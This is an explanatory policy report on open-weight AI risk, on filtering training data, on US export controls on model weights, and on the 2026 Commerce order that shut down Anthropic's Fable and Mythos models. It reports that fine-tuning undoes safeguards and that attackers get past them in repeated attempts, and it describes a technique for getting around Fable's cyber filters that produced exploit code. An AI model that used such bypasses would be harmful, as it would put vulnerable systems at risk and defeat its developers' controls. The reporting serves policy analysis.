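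The stricter filter used a list of suspicious terms and removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. A gentler version sent some of the suspect documents to a small AI classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models did much worse than the ordinary model on tests of the dangerous topics and about as well on unrelated tests.

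The researchers then tried to add the missing knowledge to the filtered models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, but the models still had far less of it than the unfiltered one. Attackers could usually undo earlier protections, which developers had added after training, within a few hundred steps. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid the main competing protection, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

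That is encouraging, but 300 million tokens is not much for a serious attacker. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost around $100 at the earlier assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get than computing power. The documents and test questions they borrowed for their experiments cost over $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection might take more expertise to assemble. They do not know how much an attacker would need.

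A more basic weakness of filtering is that a model can use a fact it never learned if someone includes it in the prompt. The filtered models answered questions well when given a passage containing the answer. A second protection, which scrambles the model's handling of dangerous topics, helped with this, but no combination of protections worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage. However, someone who can find the right passage might not need much help from the model.

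OpenAI had less success with milder filtering. It roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's training, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. This may be because the remaining data still covered most of the subject, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything on the topic.

Filtering training data seems to work much better against some harms than others. Detailed facts about pathogens come from a small number of documents, so a developer can remove them without making the model worse at writing emails. But removing everything useful for hacking would probably mean removing much of what makes the model good at programming. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering does not reliably stop toxic language, since producing it takes no special knowledge.

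The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of general-purpose AI published in February, reports that large developers have begun using such protections in real releases, but that nobody yet knows how well they work against real attackers, partly because they are hard to test reliably.

### Evidence of real misuse

In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that open-weight models had not yet been misused in a widespread, catastrophic way, but warned against taking this as evidence of safety. Smaller harms were already well documented. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents from 2023 in which people used open image models to make sexual images of others without their consent.

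The loss of monitoring also makes misuse hard to count. A company that hosts a model can close criminals' accounts and publish a report when it catches them, as OpenAI has done. No company holds similar records for a model that a criminal runs at home. Police who recover malware may be unable to tell which model helped write it, or whether any model did. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the 2026 safety report, notes that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace.

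Public records will therefore tend to overstate how often closed models are misused compared with open ones. A lack of known cases is weak evidence that criminals aren't misusing open models, but it is stronger evidence against very large harms. An outbreak or a long power cut would be hard to miss, even if nobody could identify the model involved.

### How closed models fail

Keeping weights private does not give a developer perfect control. The July 2026 industry letter, as quoted in a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva, warns of breaches, misuse and hidden failures. A closed developer can also lose control of its own models, as OpenAI did in the attack on Hugging Face.

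Ordinary misuse gets through as well. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, then

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.5, so *p* ≈ 6.7%

At that rate most attempts fail, and the provider can see every failure, so someone who fails nine times in an hour gives the provider nine chances to notice. A person using an open model whose safeguards have already been removed does not have to make those attempts.

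If someone steals a model's weights, the developer can neither monitor nor switch off the stolen copy, just as if it had published the weights. A limited release can also lead to this loss of control. Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers in 2023, but the weights soon spread to the public. If a thief keeps the weights secret, fewer people can misuse them than after an open release, but the thief may be a foreign intelligence service, and honest researchers get none of the benefits of open weights.

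These failures reduce the marginal risk of publishing weights, because some of the harm would happen even if the weights stayed private. Some marginal risk remains, because safeguards that sometimes fail still stop careless and unskilled people.

### Why the next release is a new question

A finding of low marginal risk is out of date as soon as models improve, because both sides of the subtraction change. Suppose every developer follows a rule that a new open model may be at most 5% more dangerous than the best one already available. Each release looks harmless, but after 15 of them the danger has doubled:

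1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08

Wallace and colleagues warn that if developers consider only how much risk a model adds over existing ones, a series of small steps could take open models to High capability without any one release seeming to matter. They recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk.

One developer's carelessness also affects how others assess the risk of their own models. Özcan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations. The next developer could then compare its own model with those. If one company publishes a dangerous model, its rivals can truthfully say that their equally dangerous models add little risk.

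*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers of open-weight models test for the worst case, including hostile fine-tuning. Even a good test covers only the modifications attackers could make on the day of the test. Users can later combine the weights with better tools or new data, so a model may become more dangerous after its release. But defences may also improve, and attackers will usually prefer a newer model if they can get one, so an old release does not necessarily become a bigger problem over time.

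When the evidence is this uncertain, the irreversibility of publishing weights is a reason for caution. A developer can wait six months for better tests and still publish, but it cannot take the weights back if it publishes too early. But waiting also has drawbacks, which the framework of Kapoor and colleagues does not count. If Z.ai had held GLM-5.2 back for six months, Hugging Face would have had to find another model in July.

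## How has US policy on exporting weights changed since 2024?

The US government has never required a licence to publish model weights. In January 2025 it introduced a licence requirement for sending the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce this requirement, which it repealed in November 2026. The Biden administration did not restrict published weights because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. The Trump administration promoted them, partly because it wanted American models to become the world's standard.

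### A bill and a report in 2024

In May 2024 four members of the House from both parties, led by Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the ENFORCE Act. They feared that BIS lacked clear authority over AI models, especially ones that anyone could download. The bill banned nothing itself, but it would have let the Commerce Department require licences for exporting AI systems that threaten national security, and for Americans who help foreigners develop them. The department would have decided which systems needed licences, so the effect on open-weight developers would have depended almost entirely on later regulations. The committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3, but the full House never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

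In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked for advice on published model weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president, responded in July 2024 with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report looked at marginal risk and concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting the open models of the time. It advised the government to collect information about the risks, compare it with agreed warning signs, and act if necessary, which could include limiting access to the weights of future models.

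The release of a model's weights can't be reversed, so monitoring is an awkward response to it. The advice to monitor makes more sense if closed models reach each new capability first, because officials can then study that capability before open models have it. This gave officials a reasonable amount of warning in 2024, but it gives them less now that open models may trail by only a few months.

### Why the Biden administration controlled closed weights

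The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created 4E091, the first entry for model weights on the Commerce Control List. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the broad aims as to avoid offshoring a critical technology and to make sure that "the world's AI runs on American rails."

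The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave more detailed reasoning in the rule itself, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It expected the next generation of models to make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical or biological weapons and for attackers to break into computer systems. A rival that knew a model's architecture would still need its weights, and could not train its own without thousands of advanced chips. BIS therefore wanted to control both the weights and the chips, because a rival could get around restrictions on chips alone by obtaining a copy of the weights.

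BIS said it planned to refuse most applications because a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model, and because anyone who has the weights can copy them with ordinary computers. A chip smuggler, by contrast, has to move every unit.

### What 4E091 covered

The entry had one threshold and three exclusions:

- It covered the parameters of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Parameters meant every value learned in training, and operations included later training such as fine-tuning.
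- It excluded any parameters that the developer had published, in the sense that export law gives the word.
- It excluded a model built on published parameters, unless the extra training came to more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or more than 25% of the training operations, whichever was higher.
- It excluded any model trained with fewer operations than someone would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the strongest published model on widely used benchmarks.

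BIS chose a threshold of 10²⁶ operations because companies already stored smaller models all over the world and foreign developers offered similar ones, so controlling smaller models would have achieved little. It counted operations because they are a reasonable guide to a model's capability, and because developers fix a computing budget before training. It said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

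The rule also explains how to count. For a simple layer with *N* weights, running one piece of training data forwards through the layer takes *N* multiplications and *N* additions, or 2*N* operations. Working backwards to find out how each weight should change takes another 4*N*. Training on *D* pieces of data therefore takes

2*ND* + 4*ND* = 6*ND* operations

which is where the common rule of thumb comes from. A model with 500 billion weights would reach 10²⁶ after about 33 trillion tokens.

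The last exclusion made the threshold adjustable. If *N*ₚ is the number of operations needed to match the best published model, a closed model needed a licence only if its own training reached

max(10²⁶, *N*ₚ)

As published models improved, *N*ₚ could rise above 10²⁶ and exempt more closed models from control. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download. It also specified that *N*ₚ should not fall when training methods improved, so that an uncontrolled model would not suddenly become controlled.

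BIS described this exclusion as covering closed models less powerful than the best open one, but the legal text compares the number of operations rather than capability. If a laboratory published an excellent model that others could match with only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would stay at 10²⁶. A competitor that used 3 × 10²⁶ operations on a worse closed model would still need a licence to export it.

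Two further provisions extended the entry to more models. The first covered models made abroad with advanced chips that were subject to US export rules, so a French developer training on Nvidia hardware could have needed an American licence to send its weights to Brazil. The second covered distillation, in which one model is trained on another's output. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by one closed model, the developer had to count the closed model's training operations as well. A small model that took only 10²⁵ operations, but trained mainly on unpublished data from a closed model of 3 × 10²⁶, would therefore have counted as 3.1 × 10²⁶ and fallen under the entry.

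BIS was more lenient about foreign employees. Companies based in the US or in 18 listed partners, such as Japan, Britain and Taiwan, did not need a licence to give their foreign staff in the US access to controlled weights, which export rules call a "deemed export".

### Two worked examples

Suppose an American company trains a closed model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the basic threshold, without starting from published weights. The model would be exempt from control only if *N*ₚ were above 3 × 10²⁶. In January 2025 BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the entry covered the company's model. How the model was treated then depended on its destination.

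| What the company wants to do | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|
| Send the weights to a French company in France | No licence needed, under a special exception |
| Send them to a French company's data centre in Brazil | No licence needed if the data centre meets security standards |
| Send them to a Brazilian company | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
| Send them to a company in China | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
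| Sell hosted access abroad | No new restriction |
| Publish the weights for everyone | No licence needed |

The security standards in the second row banned windows in the core server areas and required either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intruder alarm with a response within 15 minutes, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an archived copy of much of the rule. If a connection was fast enough to copy the weights out within six months, the data centre had to limit it to a narrow, reviewed interface. For a 1,400-gigabyte file, roughly the size of Kimi K3, this applied to any connection faster than about 89 kilobytes a second.

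The last row is the strangest, because the company could not send its model to one bank in Brazil without a licence that BIS would probably refuse, yet it could give the same file to anyone in the world by posting it on Hugging Face. The security standards explicitly exempt intentional publication. BIS could count on commercial interest to keep the most valuable weights private, but the rule did not require companies to do so.

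In the second example, a company downloads a published model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, fine-tunes it with another 1.5 × 10²⁵, and keeps the result private. The total is

2 × 10²⁶ + 1.5 × 10²⁵ = 2.15 × 10²⁶

which is over the threshold. But the model comes from published weights, so the company may use the allowance for extra training. A quarter of the base model's training is

0.25 × 2 × 10²⁶ = 5 × 10²⁵

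This is higher than the fixed figure of 2.5 × 10²⁵, so it is the limit. The company has used less than a third of its allowance and needs no licence under 4E091.

BIS's wording does not make fully clear whether the 25% applies to the base model's training or to the total, but the fixed figure alone would be enough here. Published accounts of the rule also give different numbers. BIS's introduction gives the fixed figure as 2 × 10²⁵, and a summary on the legal news site Mondaq gives 10²⁵ operations or 10%. The control entry is the binding text, and this company would pass under any of the three versions. A company adding 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations would pass under the control entry but fail under Mondaq's summary.

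A developer that publishes a model could also free its competitors' weaker closed models from export control. If the published model in the second example were the world's best, and nobody could match it with fewer than 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for closed models would rise to that number. The closed model of 3 × 10²⁶ operations would still need a licence, but one of 1.8 × 10²⁶ would not.

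### Why published weights escaped

The Bureau of Industry and Security left published weights alone partly because published material mostly falls outside its rules, but it also gave a practical reason. It believed that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, partly because open developers had used less computing power and partly because closed developers kept their best methods secret. It also saw benefits in open models, which let small research groups study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and let small companies build products that the big laboratories had neglected. For example, it said small companies had used open models to make many of the leading translation products.

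BIS wrote that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now", cited the NTIA report, and promised that the government would keep watching for signs of greater danger. An official who accepted this reasoning could still favour restrictions later if open models caught up with closed ones or someone found a serious new way to use them in an attack.

### From repeal to promotion

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed much tougher restrictions on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released its R1 model. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would ban AI technology imports from China and exports to it, joint research with Chinese institutions, and American investment in Chinese AI. Hawley argued that if American money and data went into Chinese AI, China would use them against the United States.

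His bill covers far more than 4E091 did because it has no computing threshold. Critics warned at the time that the import ban could make it a crime to download DeepSeek's models. The export ban could cause a similar problem for an American developer that posted weights on a public site, since people in China could download them.

On 13 May 2025, BIS, now under the Trump administration, announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, two days before exporters had to start complying. It argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-class access to American chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised both a formal notice of repeal and a replacement rule.

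BIS did not formally repeal 4E091, the control on model weights, until 19 November 2026, when it deleted the entry in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips. A control remains in the regulations until the agency publishes an amendment, whatever its officials have announced. The eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, part of the government's online copy of its regulations, still contained the exception for weights under 4E091 on 7 August 2026 and listed no amendment to that section since January 2025.

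For 18 months, the licence requirement remained in the regulations, although BIS had promised not to enforce it. A company that sent covered weights abroad during that period was relying on an announcement that officials could have withdrawn. The requirement probably never stopped an export, because BIS suspended enforcement before anyone had to comply. As a result, nobody can tell from experience whether a control on closed weights would have worked.

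In July 2025 the administration set out its own approach in *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan describes open models as valuable to startups that do not want to depend on a closed provider, to organisations that cannot send sensitive data to one, and to academic researchers. It also says open models could become global standards in business and research, which gives them geostrategic value. It leaves the choice between open and closed release to developers, but says the government should create a supportive environment for open models.

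The plan's practical measures were modest, including easier access to computing power for startups and academics and a campaign by NTIA to get small businesses to use open models. A year earlier, the same agency had recommended monitoring open models for danger. The plan also addressed security by calling for tighter enforcement of chip controls and government tests of Chinese models. But it treated American open models mainly as an export to encourage, and it set no warning signs that would lead the government to reconsider.

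### The argument after Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 weakened one of the assumptions behind the 2025 decision to exempt published weights from export controls. In July 2026 it came close to the best American models on some tests, and its safeguards were weak. An official still following NTIA's advice would have had reason to review the evidence again.

Counting operations might not have drawn attention to K3. The model uses about 104 billion of its weights for each token, so by the rule of thumb it would reach 10²⁶ operations only after

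10²⁶ / (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens

or 160 trillion. That is more than four times the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models in 2025. Moonshot has not disclosed how much data it used, and later rounds of training would add to the total, but K3 may well have fallen below the threshold. It would, however, exceed the separate size threshold in China's draft export controls.

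Officials in Washington were weighing limited measures against the use of Chinese models, but American developers feared that any restrictions would affect their own models. A group of startups made its case in a letter on 22 July, and larger companies followed two days later with another letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which Nvidia published.

NVIDIA and its co-signatories accept that published weights carry "real and distinct risks". They argue against a ban on the grounds that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. Hugging Face, one of the signatories, used a Chinese open model to contain an attack that same month. The signatories also warn that early restrictions could push innovation overseas.

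The letter asks the government for several things besides computing power for startups and researchers:

- investment in shared datasets, tools and methods of evaluation;
- no "premature restrictions" on open models;
- a clear distinction between ordinary distillation and the unlawful extraction of value from closed models.

The request about distillation could matter a good deal because an angry Congress might respond to Chinese copying with a broad ban, which would also affect American companies that distil their own models. The signatories prefer narrow legal and commercial remedies, but they do not say what these should be or how a court could enforce them against a developer in Beijing.

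The word "premature" leaves room for restrictions later. The signatories are closer to NTIA here than they might seem, because both accept that the risks are real and object to acting before there is evidence of harm. But the letter doesn't describe any evidence that would change the signatories' minds. Most of its argument is against a prohibition, so it is less useful against milder proposals, such as requiring developers to test a model before publishing it. The signatories don't mention China or export controls, although a Chinese release had set off the dispute, and their argument for openness would apply just as well to K3.

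The version of the letter dated 24 July has 25 signatories. They include model developers such as Meta, IBM and Reflection, the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and Palantir and CrowdStrike, which sell to security agencies. France's Mistral and Germany's Black Forest Labs also signed, despite the letter's title. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon are not on that version, and neither is the Allen Institute, which publishes more about its models than most of the signatories do. The list therefore does not neatly separate developers that publish weights from those that do not, and a company's absence does not show that it disagreed with the letter.

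### The August testing framework

On 4 August 2026, the White House briefed companies on a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Park, who writes for the trade news site Forkast, reports in *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review* that the framework doesn't cover open-weight models at all. Park considers this unfair to closed developers, which face 30-day federal reviews and compliance costs that anyone who publishes weights avoids.

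These details come from a single trade-press account and are uncertain. If the account is right, the exclusion is hard to defend on safety grounds, because testing before release matters more when the developer cannot recall the model. The unfairness may be smaller than Park suggests, since closed developers can decline to take part in a voluntary scheme. The government also examines open models, and CAISI had already tested Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

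The exclusion fits the administration's general policy. Officials who want American open models to spread have little reason to delay them. They also could not have made Moonshot wait 30 days, but they could have invited American publishers such as Nvidia to submit their models.

### The position in December 2026

By the end of 2026 the government had returned its attention to chips, as *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba, which is now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of these chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

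Chinese developers could also use restricted chips by renting them in data centres outside China. Commerce issued an interim rule against this on 16 November. A week later it added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

The November rule affects open weights only indirectly. A Chinese company can still download an American open model, but it may find it harder to rent enough chips to run that model for millions of customers. Chinese developers may also have less computing power to train the models they publish, which would slow the supply of those models for all users, including Americans. The rule could also matter to closed developers because it treats rented computing power as something BIS can control. The Commerce Department had already restricted access to a closed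 developer's hosted models once, in its June 2026 order to Anthropic.

None of these measures stops an American developer from publishing weights. The Diffusion Rule exempted published weights while it existed, the November rule covers chips, and the August framework is voluntary. An American company can post a model of any size on a public website without a BIS licence, as long as the release counts as published under export law.

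Congress was also concentrating on chips. In November, members were negotiating which provisions to add to the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues name four bills that these might come from, all concerning chip exports. The toughest they describe, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions. None of these proposals would require developers to keep their weights private.

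Hawley's bill is the main exception, because its ban on exporting AI technology to China could cover published weights. It is unlikely to matter in its present form, because it will lapse if it has not passed when a new Congress begins in January 2027. Hawley would then have to reintroduce it in a Senate that Democrats control by 56 seats to 44.

The new majority may take more interest in AI safety than the old one, although its plans are still vague. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice. Democrats have promised to investigate Nvidia, the administration's chip decisions and how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. But some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from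 their own committees. Congress may therefore be slow to pass a single comprehensive law.

The proposal most likely to affect publishers of weights comes not from Congress but from Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders. It wants the government to have the power to halt the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe. Officials would have to use that power before an open-weight model was released, so they would need a way to find out about dangerous models before then.

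## What happened when Washington applied export controls to Anthropic's models?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before letting any foreign person use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer, and Fable stayed off for 19 days. The US government had never before used export controls to cut off access to an AI model. Both models were closed, so the order did not affect published weights. But developers of open models soon advertised that Washington could not switch theirs off.

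### From the first letter to the return of Fable

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable, the public version, had filters that blocked many requests about cybersecurity. Mythos had fewer filters, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Anyone who got around Fable's filters might therefore gain abilities that Anthropic had reserved for those partners.

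Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic, found a way around some of the filters. Gizmodo reports that Amazon's chief executive told senior officials about the research. On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The letter, quoted in a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located". That included its own foreign employees. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

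| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | Selected security partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations |

Lutnick's second letter, dated 26 June, exempted a list of trusted organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, and that Lutnick could change the list at any time. On 30 June he lifted the requirement for both models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, help develop standards for future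 models and report malicious activity to the government.

Not all of Mythos's earlier users regained access. Anthropic said it was still working with the government to extend access to its other American and foreign partners, and National Law Review reported in the second half of July that only approved American institutions had it. The licence requirement had ended by then, so the remaining limit apparently came from an understanding between the company and the government.

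### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick did not explain in his first letter what the danger was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the fullest public defence of the controls, which came from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the administration had shown how to defeat Fable's safeguards, and that the result amounted to a working cyber weapon. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had used export controls only after the company refused. Anonymous sources also described a fear that a China-linked group would exploit the flaw, but no official has confirmed this.

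Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which was essentially to ask the model to read code and fix its flaws. After further tests, it confirmed that the technique had led Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. But weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit.

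If that is right, the order did little to keep this particular capability from attackers, who could have used Kimi instead. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it badly wanted its product back on the market. Matching the results in Amazon's report also does not show how far a determined attacker could have taken the same technique. Commerce released no technical findings that would settle the matter. In a letter of 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked for the government's evaluations and asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

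Anthropic added a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extremely strong. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, the case for an emergency order looks weaker, but this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view.

Some observers suspected the government of holding a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on rival models. Yet Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved. OpenAI limited the release at the government's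 request, without a licence order, so the administration was also restraining Anthropic's main competitor.

### The legal tool and the two authorities

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately. BIS had sent one to Nvidia in April 2025, when it stopped sales of the H20 chip to China. According to National Law Review, the only public record of that letter was Nvidia's filing with the securities regulator, in which the company said it expected to lose $5.5 billion.

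Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the Anthropic order before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review licence applications, so an application to export one shipment may get more scrutiny within government than an order that shuts down a product worldwide.

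The letter cited two legal authorities. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed that section's interagency and public notice process before treating the models as such a technology.

The other authority, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence for any item under its jurisdiction if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China, Russia or Venezuela. The item does not need to be on the Commerce Control List. This helped BIS in June, because it was not enforcing entry 4E091, which had never covered hosted access.

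The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. But section 744.22 covers a short list of countries, while the order applied to every foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. It is hard to see how a risk of diversion to Chinese spies justifies cutting off Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models when it lost access.

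Harvard Law Review also considers whether the administration could have used sanctions law instead. The Treasury already uses emergency economic powers to ban some cloud services to Russia, so in one respect those powers fit hosted access better than export controls do. But they have an exemption for informational materials, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

### Is a prompt and its answer an export?

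When a Canadian programmer in Toronto asks Fable to check some code, her text travels to a computer that runs the model, and the answer travels back. The weights, the architecture and Anthropic's source code stay where they were. Tech Policy Press points out that export rules assume an identifiable item passing from one party to another, whereas anyone can use a hosted model at any time.

Commerce has power over this exchange only if something controlled left the United States or, when the programmer is in California, Anthropic "released" technology or source code to her. BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release. Theoretical access does not count either, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user sees the model's answers, from which she can learn very little about its weights.

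BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing also favours Anthropic. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the agency said that using software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power. Their reading is reasonable, though legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

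Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release, because each answer gives away a little of the provider's technology. Anthropic itself has often complained that Chinese laboratories distil its models.

The article answers with a comparison to ordinary software. With a lot of work, a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from object code, the compiled program that a computer runs. Yet BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as a deemed export. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not create a release, the possibility of distillation presumably does not either.

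This comparison works for the programmer in California but less well for the one in Toronto, because sending controlled object code abroad is still an export. Her case therefore depends more on the cloud opinions. Distillation is also a real concern, given how much of it Anthropic reports, but it takes huge numbers of prompts. That makes it a much better reason to restrict customers who send that many than to ban someone from checking a page of code.

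### Individual answers as controlled technology

Commerce could avoid the problem of release by arguing that the model's answers are controlled. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, whether a person or a machine wrote it. If Fable explained to a foreign user how to make a controlled radar component, the explanation might count as technology, and the user would clearly have received it.

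Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes how the Law Reform Institute tested this possibility. The institute worked with an expert on the separate export rules for military technology and asked models from four American developers straightforward questions. Every model gave information that those rules would probably control in at least one category of weapons or equipment. Nobody built anything from the answers, so they may have been wrong, and the institute treats the test only as a proof of concept.

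The article argues that the company running a closed model is the exporter, because it decides who gets access, while the user only receives the information. It adds that companies may not always be able to rely on the exclusion for published information, because a model may combine public facts into guidance that nobody has published and gives it to one user rather than to the public.

This theory seems stronger than the claim that every use of a model releases the model, but it supports a much narrower order because most answers contain nothing that export law controls. Lutnick's letter named the two models but did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to make. Rozenshtein suggests that Commerce would have to defend the blanket ban as a precaution by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The dispute would then again depend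 on the facts about Amazon's technique.

Applying the theory to each answer would also be difficult. Specialists may need hours to decide whether a technical document is controlled, and the result can depend on the reader's nationality, which users can misstate. To eliminate the risk, a provider would have to refuse much ordinary engineering and scientific work.

### Why the weights are an easier case

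If Anthropic sent Fable's weights to a company in Toronto, Commerce would not need any of these theories, because a file would leave the country and the company could run the model without Anthropic's help. Rozenshtein calls the weights "the actual technology item itself", and according to Harvard Law Review, giving a foreign employee access to them is probably a release. Commerce had already written a control for closed weights, but the exclusion for published material would complicate its case against open ones.

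A control limited to the weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign engineers and would not have affected Fable's ordinary users. Rozenshtein warns that those engineers include some of the people needed to repair the safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, claim that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most engineers at American laboratories, because up to 70% of the technical staff at the leading ones are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom export law does not treat as foreign persons.

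### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, was an Anthropic customer and went to court before Anthropic did. It filed *Legion Legaltech v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company's developers included Canadians working from Canada. This gave the American company a direct interest in foreign access, and it said that losing Fable threatened its existence.

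Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a temporary block. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI.

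Anthropic was not a party to the case and publicly thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter. A week after Legion sued, Commerce lifted the order. Legion then dropped the suit, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from its law firm, Spencer Fane. The court therefore never decided whether hosted access is an export.

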